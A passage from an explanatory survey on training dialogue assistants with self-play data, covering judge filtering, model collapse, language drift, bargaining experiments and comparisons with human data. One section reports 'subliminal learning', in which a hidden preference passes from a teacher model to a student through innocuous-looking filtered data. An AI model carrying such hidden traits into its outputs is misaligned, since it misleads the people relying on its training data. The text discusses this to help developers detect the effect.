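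New models trained on the generator's unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, even with 10 million examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. With 10 million examples, the new models began to outperform the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65. A filter with that breakdown point could keep every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones, so only about a third of the answers it kept would be correct. Training may tolerate this many errors because wrong answers to a calculation differ from one another, unlike in a two-label task, where there is only one way to be wrong.

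In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on an eighth of a collection of human-written news summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. A model trained on the eighth of its summaries that overlapped most with the human ones beat a model trained on the whole human set. Filtering this way requires the human summaries, which a developer facing a cold start would lack.

They also tried filters that didn't use the human summaries. Keeping the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability produced a model better than the generator. Using a fine-tuned Llama-3's probabilities instead worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries, so a stronger model isn't always a better filter.

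The researchers could estimate the breakdown points before training, and these points predicted how well each filter would do. A developer can make a similar estimate by labelling a few hundred dialogues by hand and comparing ψ/φ for several judges. The estimate will be rough. For example, if a judge keeps 20% of 210 bad dialogues, the margin of error on that rate is about five percentage points.

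### Judges from the generator's own family

A judge may also rate dialogues higher because they resemble its own writing. A filter based on probability builds in this bias, since a language model gives high probability to its own phrasing. A judge that reads and scores dialogues could have a similar bias if the same training shaped both how it writes and how it scores writing.

The experiment with summaries is only indirect evidence of this. Llama-2 wrote all the summaries, so neither filter could choose one family's writing over another's. Favoring text that Llama-2 rated as likely even helped in this experiment, and Feng and colleagues suggest that doing so picked out easy-to-learn examples. The model also gained from articles it hadn't seen in its first training.

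If a judge favors dialogues from its own model family, filtering changes the mixture of a dataset written by several generators. Suppose two model families each write half of the airline's dialogues, equally well, and the judge keeps 60% of those from its own family and 40% of the others. The kept set is then 60% from the judge's family, and that family's stock phrases become more common. A developer can check for this bias by running the judge on dialogues from both families that people have rated equally good.

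Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 20% of bad dialogues, and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts about 10%. If all three make the same errors, it still accepts 20%. In APIGen-MT, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 helped write the tasks, judge them and simulate the conversations, so the judges may have missed some of the same errors as the writers, a problem that the tests run by programs don't have.

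A judge's bias can also cancel the benefit of filtering. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a verifier with mistaken beliefs, using linear regression, where the aim is to estimate a set of true parameters. The verifier accepts data that fit its own estimate of those parameters. One round of filtering and training reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, so the round helps only if the reduction outweighs the verifier's bias. If the cycle continues with enough data, the model ends up at the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the result.

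### Customers who disappear

Even a judge that makes no mistakes changes which situations remain in the data. Sheen and Zhou (2026) show this in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, using a verifier that measures every error exactly. In their model, the error of a generated answer is the generator's existing error on that input plus random noise, and the verifier accepts the answer if the total is small enough.

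When generation has little noise, the filter accepts mainly inputs that the generator already handles well, so the generator learns little from them. More noise sometimes cancels the generator's error by chance, producing useful answers that correct a real weakness. Too much noise makes the training data unreliable, so a moderate amount works best. Sheen and Zhou compare this noise to a language model's temperature. They also prove that when training updates only some of the parameters, a stricter filtering threshold can make the result worse, partly because fewer examples remain.

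The same thing can happen to types of customer. Suppose 20% of the airline's simulated customers are terse, and the agent succeeds with 30% of them and 70% of the others. Of 10,000 dialogues, 600 with terse customers and 5,600 with the others succeed. If the airline keeps only the successes, the share of terse customers falls from 20% to 9.7%. If the next generator reproduces these proportions and the success rates stay the same, a second round of filtering reduces it to 4.4%.

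The second drop happens only if the generator learns its mix of customers from the filtered data, for example when one model learns to write both sides. If the developer resets the mix before each round, the share stays at 9.7%, but the agent still gets the least practice with the customers it serves worst.

A developer can correct the proportions by filtering each group separately. To bring terse customers back to 20%, the airline could keep all 600 of their successful dialogues and only 2,400 of those with other customers, but this would discard 3,200 good dialogues. It could instead generate about 2,700 more dialogues with terse customers. If they succeeded at the same rate, this would restore the balance without discarding any good dialogues.

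Yi and colleagues filtered images of handwritten digits separately for each digit, keeping the most realistic 10%, because the digits that were easiest to generate would otherwise have dominated. The verifier still rejected too many of the harder variants. Quotas for terse customers would have a similar limit, because the successful dialogues that filled them would still come mostly from customers with simple requests.

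### Traits that pass through a filter

Some properties of generated data can't be found in any single example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pick up another model's preferences from data that seemed unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model then trains on the remaining lists without the instruction. In some cases, it names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

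The filter works as intended and accepts every valid list of numbers, so f is the same for all of them. But the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, and this difference in q remains in the filtered data. A stricter filter for words about cats wouldn't help, because the lists contain no words.

The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student being closely related. Nature Asia's summary of the 2026 *Nature* version gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. The researchers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning*, say that when a student has nearly the same weights as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's. This can change the student's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the training data. Cloud therefore suggests using a generator from another model family or with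 a different base model.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of this addition. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

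The system prompt mattered as much. The model that reached 50.4% was trained and tested with the same system prompt. When tested without one, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. These results come from open models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results don't establish how robust the effect is in GPT-4.1.

The effect appeared when the generator and the model in training were the same, as they often are in self-play. An exact copy with the same prompt has no extra trait to pass on, but developers often give the generator different instructions or train it further. Suppose the airline tells its generating agent to promote upgrades, then deletes every dialogue that mentions one. An agent trained from the same model on the remaining dialogues might still become pushier. This is only a possibility, because Nief and colleagues trained their models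 on lists of numbers and tested simple preferences, such as favourite animals, trees and bands.

A generator from another family should reduce this risk, although it adds its own visible habits to the data. If the airline uses the same model for both roles, it can train a second agent on dialogues generated without the instruction and compare the two. It should run the comparison with both the system prompt from training and the one it will use with customers, since a hidden preference may appear with only one of them.

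## What happens when models train repeatedly on their own conversations

Once the airline has trained an agent on self-play dialogues, it can use that agent to generate more, train on those too, and repeat this as often as it likes. Each round costs little, but each new agent learns from the previous one's dialogues, including their mistakes and omissions.

Developers repeatedly train models on their own conversations in two ways. In a batch loop, a model writes a set of dialogues, the developer fine-tunes a model on them, and the new model writes the next set. The main danger is model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and quality declines later. In a live loop, both models are trained by reinforcement learning as they interact, so each adapts to a partner that is also changing. They may settle on wording or tactics that work only between themselves. Both loops change the models'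 weights, whereas a single long conversation can become narrower without changing them.

### How a rare customer disappears

Suppose 1% of the airline's dialogues involve a customer who has lost her booking reference, and the next model trains on a random sample of 100 dialogues. The chance that the sample contains no such customer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If that happens, and each model reproduces exactly the proportions in its training data, neither the next model nor its successors will write such a dialogue unless outside data is added.

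If she survives the first draw, she has to survive the next one too. The chance that she has disappeared by the fifth generation is about 73%.

Larger samples delay the loss. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten such customers, and the chance of missing all of them in one generation is about 1 in 23,000. But their number drifts from one generation to the next, and by the tenth the chance that they have disappeared is about 18%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

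If the loop runs long enough, only one kind of dialogue remains. Each kind's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so dialogues featuring the customer with the lost reference, which started at 1%, have a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

Real language models don't copy proportions this exactly. Pretraining text includes accounts of people losing things, so a model may write a customer who has lost something even if its fine-tuning data contains none. The pretraining text then serves as the outside data. But developers often generate text at a low temperature, which removes rare cases faster than chance alone would. Keeping only successful dialogues can have the same effect on customers the agent serves badly.

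### The shrinking bell curve

The same thing happens to quantities, such as the length of a customer's message. Suppose the lengths follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Each generation draws M lengths from the previous generation's curve, then fits a new curve to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean always sits a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

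E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/M) σ²ₜ

With M = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%. With M = 10,000, it is still 99%.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M keeps the average variance constant, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because a few runs with large variance offset the shrinking variance in nearly all the others. Similarly, a gambler who wins or loses half of his money on each bet, with equal odds, keeps the same average wealth, but one win and one loss leave him with 75% of what he had.

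The centre of the curve also shifts. With the corrected estimate, its expected squared distance from the true mean grows by σ²/M each generation, without limit. The final curve is therefore narrow and probably centred away from the true mean.

### The original experiment

Shumailov's group introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, and a 2024 article in *Nature* made it widely known. The researchers name three sources of error: samples may be small, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model.

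In their language test, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage in the training set, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset, and the researchers repeated the process for nine generations.

Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real articles. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly, although these models also trained for twice as many passes.

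Over successive generations, the models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made the later models worse.

The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and so removes unusual text from the first generation. This probably sped up the collapse, but every generation continued passages from the real articles, which should have slowed it. A self-play loop includes no real text unless the developer keeps using real first messages as seeds.

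### Keeping the original data

The harsher version of that experiment discards all earlier data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it.

They began with linear regression, where a model estimates d unknown numbers from noisy examples. Let σ² be the noise and T the number of examples that each generation adds. If every generation replaces the data, the error at generation g is

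σ²d / (T − d − 1) × g

If the data accumulates, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Generation i contributes only 1/i of the data available at that point, so its noise shifts the estimate 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

When data accumulates, later models also train on more of it, which could explain the difference by itself. The researchers therefore considered a third case, in which each generation trains on a purely synthetic dataset that grows at the same rate. The table gives approximate errors relative to the first generation.

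| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In this setting, more synthetic data slows the growth of error, but only the original data stops it from growing without limit. Even then, the error never falls below that of the first generation.

Language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose over the generations when the models' output replaced the earlier training data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the first dataset helps even when models wrote it.

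Image models were a partial exception, because the error still rose slowly when the researchers accumulated pictures of faces. The generated faces kept the main kinds of variation but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A developer who watched only the average error might miss a similar loss of detail in a set of dialogues.

### When a little synthetic data is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. They mixed real and synthetic examples in one dataset and asked what happens as it grows. With T examples in total, a synthetic share p, equal noise in both kinds of data and many examples per unknown number, the error is approximately

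σ²d/T + p²c²

As the dataset grows, the first term disappears but the second remains, because c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the real one, and more examples of the wrong rule don't correct it. Unless the developer removes nearly all the synthetic data, the error stops falling at p²c². Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem either, since with enough real data their best weight approaches zero.

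According to the abstract, training data that is even 1% synthetic can cause this collapse. This is true under the paper's definition, but the effect may be tiny. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 50% synthetic share leaves a permanent error of 0.25, while a 1% share leaves 0.0001. The smaller error would only matter with around 10,000 examples for each parameter the model estimates.

The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about the synthetic data. In the accumulation experiment, it comes from a model fitted to the original data, so its errors are sampling noise and would shrink if the original dataset were larger. In Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis, the mismatch between synthetic and real data stays the same however much data there is. Self-play dialogues probably contain both kinds of error. An agent that occasionally misquotes a fee adds noise, whereas a simulated customer who is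 always more polite than real people creates a lasting mismatch that a few human dialogues in the mix won't remove.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 on a mix of children's stories and stories that another GPT-2 had written. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point.

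### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers also disagree about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on the subject in *Position* and found eight definitions. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the review isn't neutral, but its distinctions are useful. The table applies them to the airline.

| Definition of collapse | What it could mean for the airline |
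|---|---|
| The average error rises sharply | The agent is useless after a few rounds |
| The average error rises at all | The agent is slightly worse than one trained on real dialogues |
| The error grows without limit | Every further round makes the agent worse |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Nearly all dialogues are the same |
| Additional data helps less than it should | Doubling the number of dialogues brings little improvement |
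| Distinct kinds of content vanish or merge | The agent confuses refunds with rebookings |
| Rare cases vanish | No customer ever loses a booking reference |
| Invented content appears | The agent offers a type of ticket that doesn't exist |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows that a model has collapsed. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser's group counted it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

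Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic or endless rise in error unlikely for models pretrained on the web, because developers keep the existing web data after each model and keep adding compute and better data. In the simple model of vanishing customers, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the original distribution. For web-sized data, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. They do expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

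These arguments carry over poorly to self-play fine-tuning. A company may train each new agent on a few hundred selected dialogues instead of trillions of tokens, so rare cases can vanish within a few rounds. It is also common to replace old data with new data each round. In their bargaining experiment, Liao and colleagues trained each round only on the best games from that round. An airline can avoid this by storing its earlier dialogues. At a cold start, however, the oldest of these are themselves synthetic, and whatever they lack will still be missing later.

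### The state of the debate in 2026

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. For that case, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a lower bound on the damage for Gaussian data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) follows Dohmatob's group and concludes that long-term use of synthetic data, even in small amounts, can limit what developers gain from larger models and datasets. Geng and colleagues instead cite the view that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. Xie and Hu report both that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that accumulating real data mitigates it, but they don't reconcile the two claims.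 Most of the tension goes away once each claim is matched to its definition of collapse, because the error can stay bounded while additional data stops helping and rare cases disappear.

*FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to how companies update models by adding new human text at every stage while the model rewrote all the older text. The human share fell from 100% to about a sixth over six stages. The researchers couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages, which suggests that fresh human data delays collapse even when the developer doesn't keep the old data.

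They also propose a change to the training loss. Models assign unusually high probability to text they generated, so the method skips every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. In the loss formula for training on dialogues, this means setting the mask mₜ to 0 for those tokens as well as for the customer's. With this change, the models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. For an airline, the method might reduce the model's drift toward stock phrases, but it couldn't restore a kind of customer missing from the data. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because in a simulation with a bell curve, a slightly lower one could make the variance grow out of control.

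These language experiments used Wikipedia articles, children's stories and, in the last case, also mathematics problems and everyday scenarios, but no dialogues. For dialogue, the closest evidence from a batch loop comes from the repeated self-talk that became unstable when too few conversations passed the filter, and from the bargaining experiment described below. Zhu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that researchers had reached no consensus on whether generated data causes collapse. Filtering the data with an accurate verifier is another possible remedy, with the limits already described.

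Until there is better evidence, a developer can watch for early signs. Xie and Hu list rising probabilities for common tokens, falling entropy, fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare cases. Measuring performance on rare cases requires a fixed test set that includes them, which the airline should set aside before the first round.

### Language drift when both speakers learn

In a batch loop, a developer can read the dialogues before training on them. But when both speakers learn during play, the reward may be the only thing guiding their language. If the airline rewards its agent and simulated traveller for completing a rebooking quickly, they could come to use "Sunday Sunday" to mean the evening flight. The booking would be correct and the reward high, but no real customer would understand the agent, a problem researchers call language drift.

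Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, with the same game of books, hats and balls that Liao's group later used. They collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. Two copies of the network then bargained with each other, and the researchers used the copies' scores for reinforcement learning. When they updated both copies, the language diverged from human English.

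Lewis and colleagues addressed this by updating only one copy of the model and freezing the other after it had learned to imitate people. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, the learning copy also received one update on the human negotiations. These updates serve much the same purpose as the original data in an accumulating dataset. The language still drifted a little. Perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although they note that this may partly reflect a different bargaining strategy.

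The learned tactics carried over to people less well than the language did. The table gives average scores out of 10, with a failed negotiation counting as zero. "Planning" means the model simulated several possible endings of the conversation before choosing each message.

| Model | Score against the fixed copy | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
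| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The trained models often repeated the same demand in different words. The fixed copy they trained against tended to give in, but people preferred walking away with nothing to accepting. So preventing the language from drifting isn't enough, because a model can write fluent English and still learn tactics that work only on its training partner.

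### Ten rounds of bargaining with GPT-3.5

Seven years later, Liao and colleagues got much better results with a pretrained language model. Their method lies between the two loops because both players change after every round, as in a live loop, but learn by fine-tuning on selected games.

They varied the objective. If a player's own items are worth X and the other player's are worth Y, the reward is

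R = X + λY

With λ = 0, players care only about their own points. With λ = 1, they share the total and should cooperate. With λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. To test the first two versions, the researchers had 60 crowdworkers play 1,175 games against the models.

Training worked at least as well for cooperation as for ordinary bargaining. The average cooperative score, out of a maximum of 19, rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play and from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 with people. The score with people began to fall before the tenth round.

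Self-play failed when the game was strictly competitive, although this is the only version in which theory favours it. The models learned to reach agreements with their own copies but not with other partners. Their results against GPT-4, measured over 100 games per round, did not improve. One reason may be that fully rational opponents gain nothing from talking in such a game, so the models have little to learn from the dialogue.

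The language remained intelligible. Measured with GPT-4, the share of messages that contradicted the facts of the game or an earlier agreement fell from 27% to 6% in ordinary bargaining and from 24% to 4% in cooperative games. Ordinary bargaining games became shorter and their vocabulary shrank, while cooperative games became longer and their vocabulary held steady or grew. Whether the wording narrows therefore depends on the reward as well as the loop, since cooperating players gain by sharing more information.

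The models showed signs of having adapted to copies of themselves. After cooperative training, 90% of self-play games ended in a deal that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other, compared with 38% of games with people. Part of this gap arose because people didn't always read the models' long messages to the end.

Most of the gain came from the initial fine-tuning on human data. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 human games, its score against people in ordinary bargaining rose from 0.7 to 4.8. Two rounds of self-play raised it to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. When the model started with games written by GPT-4 instead, its score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds and then fell to 3.6. These human tests were small, but they suggest that developers should test the model with people after every round and be ready to stop early.

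Liao's group offers several reasons why the model avoided the drift seen in 2017. Ten rounds may have been too few for it to overfit to its partner, and a stronger language model may be more robust. GPT-3.5 was also trained on text by many people, so playing against itself may be more like playing against a varied population.

### A user rewarded for rational resistance

The 2017 models exploited a partner that gave in too easily. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes Mentalized Adversarial Self-Play (MASP), which trains the partner to resist. The paper uses MASP for conversations in which the assistant tries to change the user's mind, such as persuading someone to give to charity.

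Both sides first learn to imitate human dialogues, which gives each a warm-start model. Reinforcement learning then updates them in turn, with one side frozen while the other learns. Before this, the researchers train a separate model to estimate the user's mental state from the conversation. It describes the user's beliefs, desires and intentions in words and scores how receptive, confident and positive the user is. A program converts these descriptions and scores into a vector z.

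Progress, s, is 0 at the user's own starting state and 1 at a target state, such as being willing to donate. If Δs is the change in one turn, the rewards are

assistant: w₁Δs − w₂‖ẑ − z‖²

user: −w₁Δs + w₃q

Here ẑ is the assistant's estimate of the user's state, based only on the conversation, and the w's are weights. The assistant gains reward for moving the user towards the target and loses reward for misjudging the user. The user gains reward for resisting, but its reward also depends on q, which is +1 when an LLM judge finds the reply rational and −1 when it finds it irrational, so a user who refuses everything for no reason scores badly.

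To limit drift, training also penalises both sides for moving away from their warm-start models. In the ideal case, a penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of a reply by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Suppose the warm-start model would write an odd code phrase once in a million replies, and the phrase earns 1 point more reward than ordinary wording. The phrase ends up in about 2% of replies if β is 0.1, but in fewer than 0.02% if β is 0.2. A reply that has zero probability under the warm-start model can never appear, however high its reward would be.

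The next table shows results for charity persuasion with Qwen3-4B on 99 test dialogues. The compliant user imitates people, and the difficult one has learned to resist. A success counts as rational only if the judge found the user's behaviour consistently reasonable up to that point. The scaffold is a fixed set of planning aids that help the assistant open the conversation and ask for a commitment.

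| Assistant | Success, compliant user | Success, difficult user | Rational success, difficult user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human dialogues only | 0.616 | 0.576 | 0.455 |
| Scaffold without adversarial self-play | 0.677 | 0.616 | 0.384 |
| MASP with the scaffold removed | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.394 |
| Full MASP | 0.859 | 0.788 | 0.566 |

Full MASP did best with both users. Without the scaffold, though, the assistant trained through self-play was hardly better than one given plain fine-tuning. The large gain needs both self-play and the scaffold, so adversarial training alone doesn't explain it. For rational success with the difficult user, the advantage over fine-tuning was within the margin of error.

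Results on other tasks were mixed. In emotional support, MASP succeeded in 99% to 100% of conversations, partly because a conversation counted as a success if the user felt somewhat better. In price negotiation, the buyer had more difficulty with the seller trained only to imitate people than with the one trained to resist, so adversarial training doesn't always produce a tougher partner.

Liu and colleagues had people check the judge on 425 turns, and they agreed with it on 91.8% of them. But no person talked to the trained assistants, so all the success rates come from simulated users. The 2017 experiment shows how much such rates can overstate a model's success with people.

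MASP also doesn't solve the cold-start problem, because both warm-start models learn from human dialogues. An airline with no such dialogues could warm-start the models on self-play data instead, but the penalty would then keep the simulated traveller's behaviour close to that of a role-playing chatbot.

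## Whether assistants trained on self-play data match those trained on human data

Varied, lifelike and carefully filtered dialogues can still produce a poor assistant. The most direct way to compare datasets is to train a copy of the same model on each and have people use the copies, but this is slow and expensive. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the only study with human participants reported for UserRL, an earlier method for training assistants with simulated users, was a preliminary one with five people.

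Most researchers use LLM judges instead. Some find synthetic data worse than human data, and others find it as good or better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they match the datasets, which judge they use and who wrote the human data.

### Why the comparisons conflict

Researchers can compare synthetic and human data at equal size or equal cost. Training one assistant on 5,000 synthetic examples and another on 5,000 human ones shows whether a synthetic example teaches as much as a human one. If they instead spend 1,000 dollars on each kind, the comparison shows which is the better purchase. A synthetic example can cost less than a hundredth as much as a human one, so synthetic data can be the better purchase even when each example teaches less.

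The choice of judge can also reverse a result. In *MentalChat16K*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to answer questions about mental health. They trained one version of each model on about 10,000 exchanges written by GPT-3.5, one on about 6,000 from real sessions between health coaches and people caring for dying relatives, and one on both. Two LLM judges scored the answers on seven criteria, so each judge compared the versions 49 times, once per model and criterion. GPT-4 scored the version trained only on synthetic data highest in 48 comparisons, while Gemini Pro scored the version trained only on real sessions highest in 42.

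Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favoured the style of GPT-3.5, its predecessor. But four human evaluators also ranked the synthetic version first for five of the seven models. They ranked the version trained on both kinds of data first for the other two. The real sessions were at a disadvantage because a 7-billion-parameter model had condensed each page of transcript into a single question and answer. The test questions came from Reddit and a mental health forum, where few users were likely to be caring for someone in a hospice.

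LLM judges may also miss faults that experts notice. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, DeepSeek-V2's average scores per criterion ranged from 8.78 to 9.18 for 50 real medical dialogues and from 8.40 to 9.06 for 50 synthetic ones. Human experts' scores ranged from 9.67 to 10 for the real dialogues and from 7.51 to 8.49 for the synthetic ones.

Human data varies in quality too. *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* (2025) compares synthetic dialogues, in which an assistant guides someone through a practical task, with dialogues collected from people. Human raters gave one of the human collections between 2.50 and 2.88 on four criteria, while the synthetic dialogues averaged above 3. In many of the human dialogues, untrained people played the assistant and didn't keep to a professional standard. An airline with recordings of its best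 agents would be comparing synthetic data with much better human dialogues.

"Human" training data often comes only partly from people. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, paired requests written by people with replies written by models. Models trained on these pairs outperformed those trained on existing datasets. By contrast, in *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), a model trained on filtered synthetic requests scored 54.7, compared with 46.8 or 50.7 for real WildChat requests, depending on whether the researchers filtered them. The researchers think the real requests were noisier. These results conflict on whether people or models should write the user's side, and the answer may depend on how carefully the developer selects the requests.

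### Assistants that differ only in their simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues, tests how much the simulated user matters. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model. Each copy was paired with a different simulated user for roughly 100,000 conversations of up to five user messages each. The training method and the two LLM judges that supplied the reward were the same for every copy.

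All the simulated users were versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The simplest was a role-playing user that wrote every message from a short description of its aim. A second began with a real first message from WildChat and improvised the rest. A third did the same but also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes frequent typos. The fourth, a trained user model, also began with a real first message but was fine-tuned on the users' side of 268,636 WildChat conversations.

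The researchers then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an assistant's help. Each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose one each time, and the conversation continued from that reply. With W wins and T ties in n comparisons, an assistant's win rate is

(W + T/2) / n

so 50% means that people had no overall preference.

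The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user won 50.6% of the time against the original assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so 100,000 simulated conversations produced no improvement that people could detect. The assistant trained with the trained user model won 58.1% of the time against the original (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user. Participants often called its replies personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long.

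This test doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning the simulated user on human writing, because the trained user model also began with real messages, while the role-playing user in the human study made up its own. WildBench, an automatic test based on 1,024 real conversations, can separate the two effects. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three LLM judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The table shows the results alongside those from the human study.

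| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the original, WildBench | Win rate over the original, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-playing, writes every message | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Trained user model, real first message | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

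Real first messages raised the share of requirements met by three percentage points, and adding personas raised it by about one more. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error. The trained user model made a larger difference. Its assistant beat the one trained with the role-playing user 60.0% of the time when both simulated users began with real messages. So real first messages probably explain some, but not all, of the gap in the human study.

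The advantage also depended on the task. Compared with the simplest role-playing user, the trained user model raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The difference wasn't statistically significant in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on problem-solving ability, which practice with a more realistic user doesn't improve. The human study used only writing tasks, where the benefit was likely to be greatest.

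Using a larger model as the role-playing user didn't clearly help. With personas, the assistant met 57.7% of the requirements after training with the original 14-billion-parameter user and 59.2% with a newer 32-billion-parameter one, but the difference wasn't significant. Trained user models did benefit from size. Assistants trained with user models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, although only the increase from 14 to 32 billion brought a clear gain. The researchers didn't test the much larger models that many developers now use to play the user.

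A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulated user from its training could miss weaknesses that appear with a different user. An assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user scored 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that same user, almost the same as the 88.7 for an assistant trained with the trained user model. When tested with the trained user model, the two assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively.

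The assistants were small, including those in the repeat experiment, which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ranked the simulated users in the same order. A larger assistant may already cope with vague or impatient users and have less to gain. The experiments also covered only general chat in English, so they don't show how well the method would work for an airline agent that has to follow a policy and change bookings.

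### Training on real conversations directly

The trained user model learned from real conversations, so its success doesn't show that self-play works without human data. A developer with such conversations could also train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues tried this by having a copy of the assistant write the next reply at each point in real WildChat conversations, without a simulated user. The same judges scored the replies.

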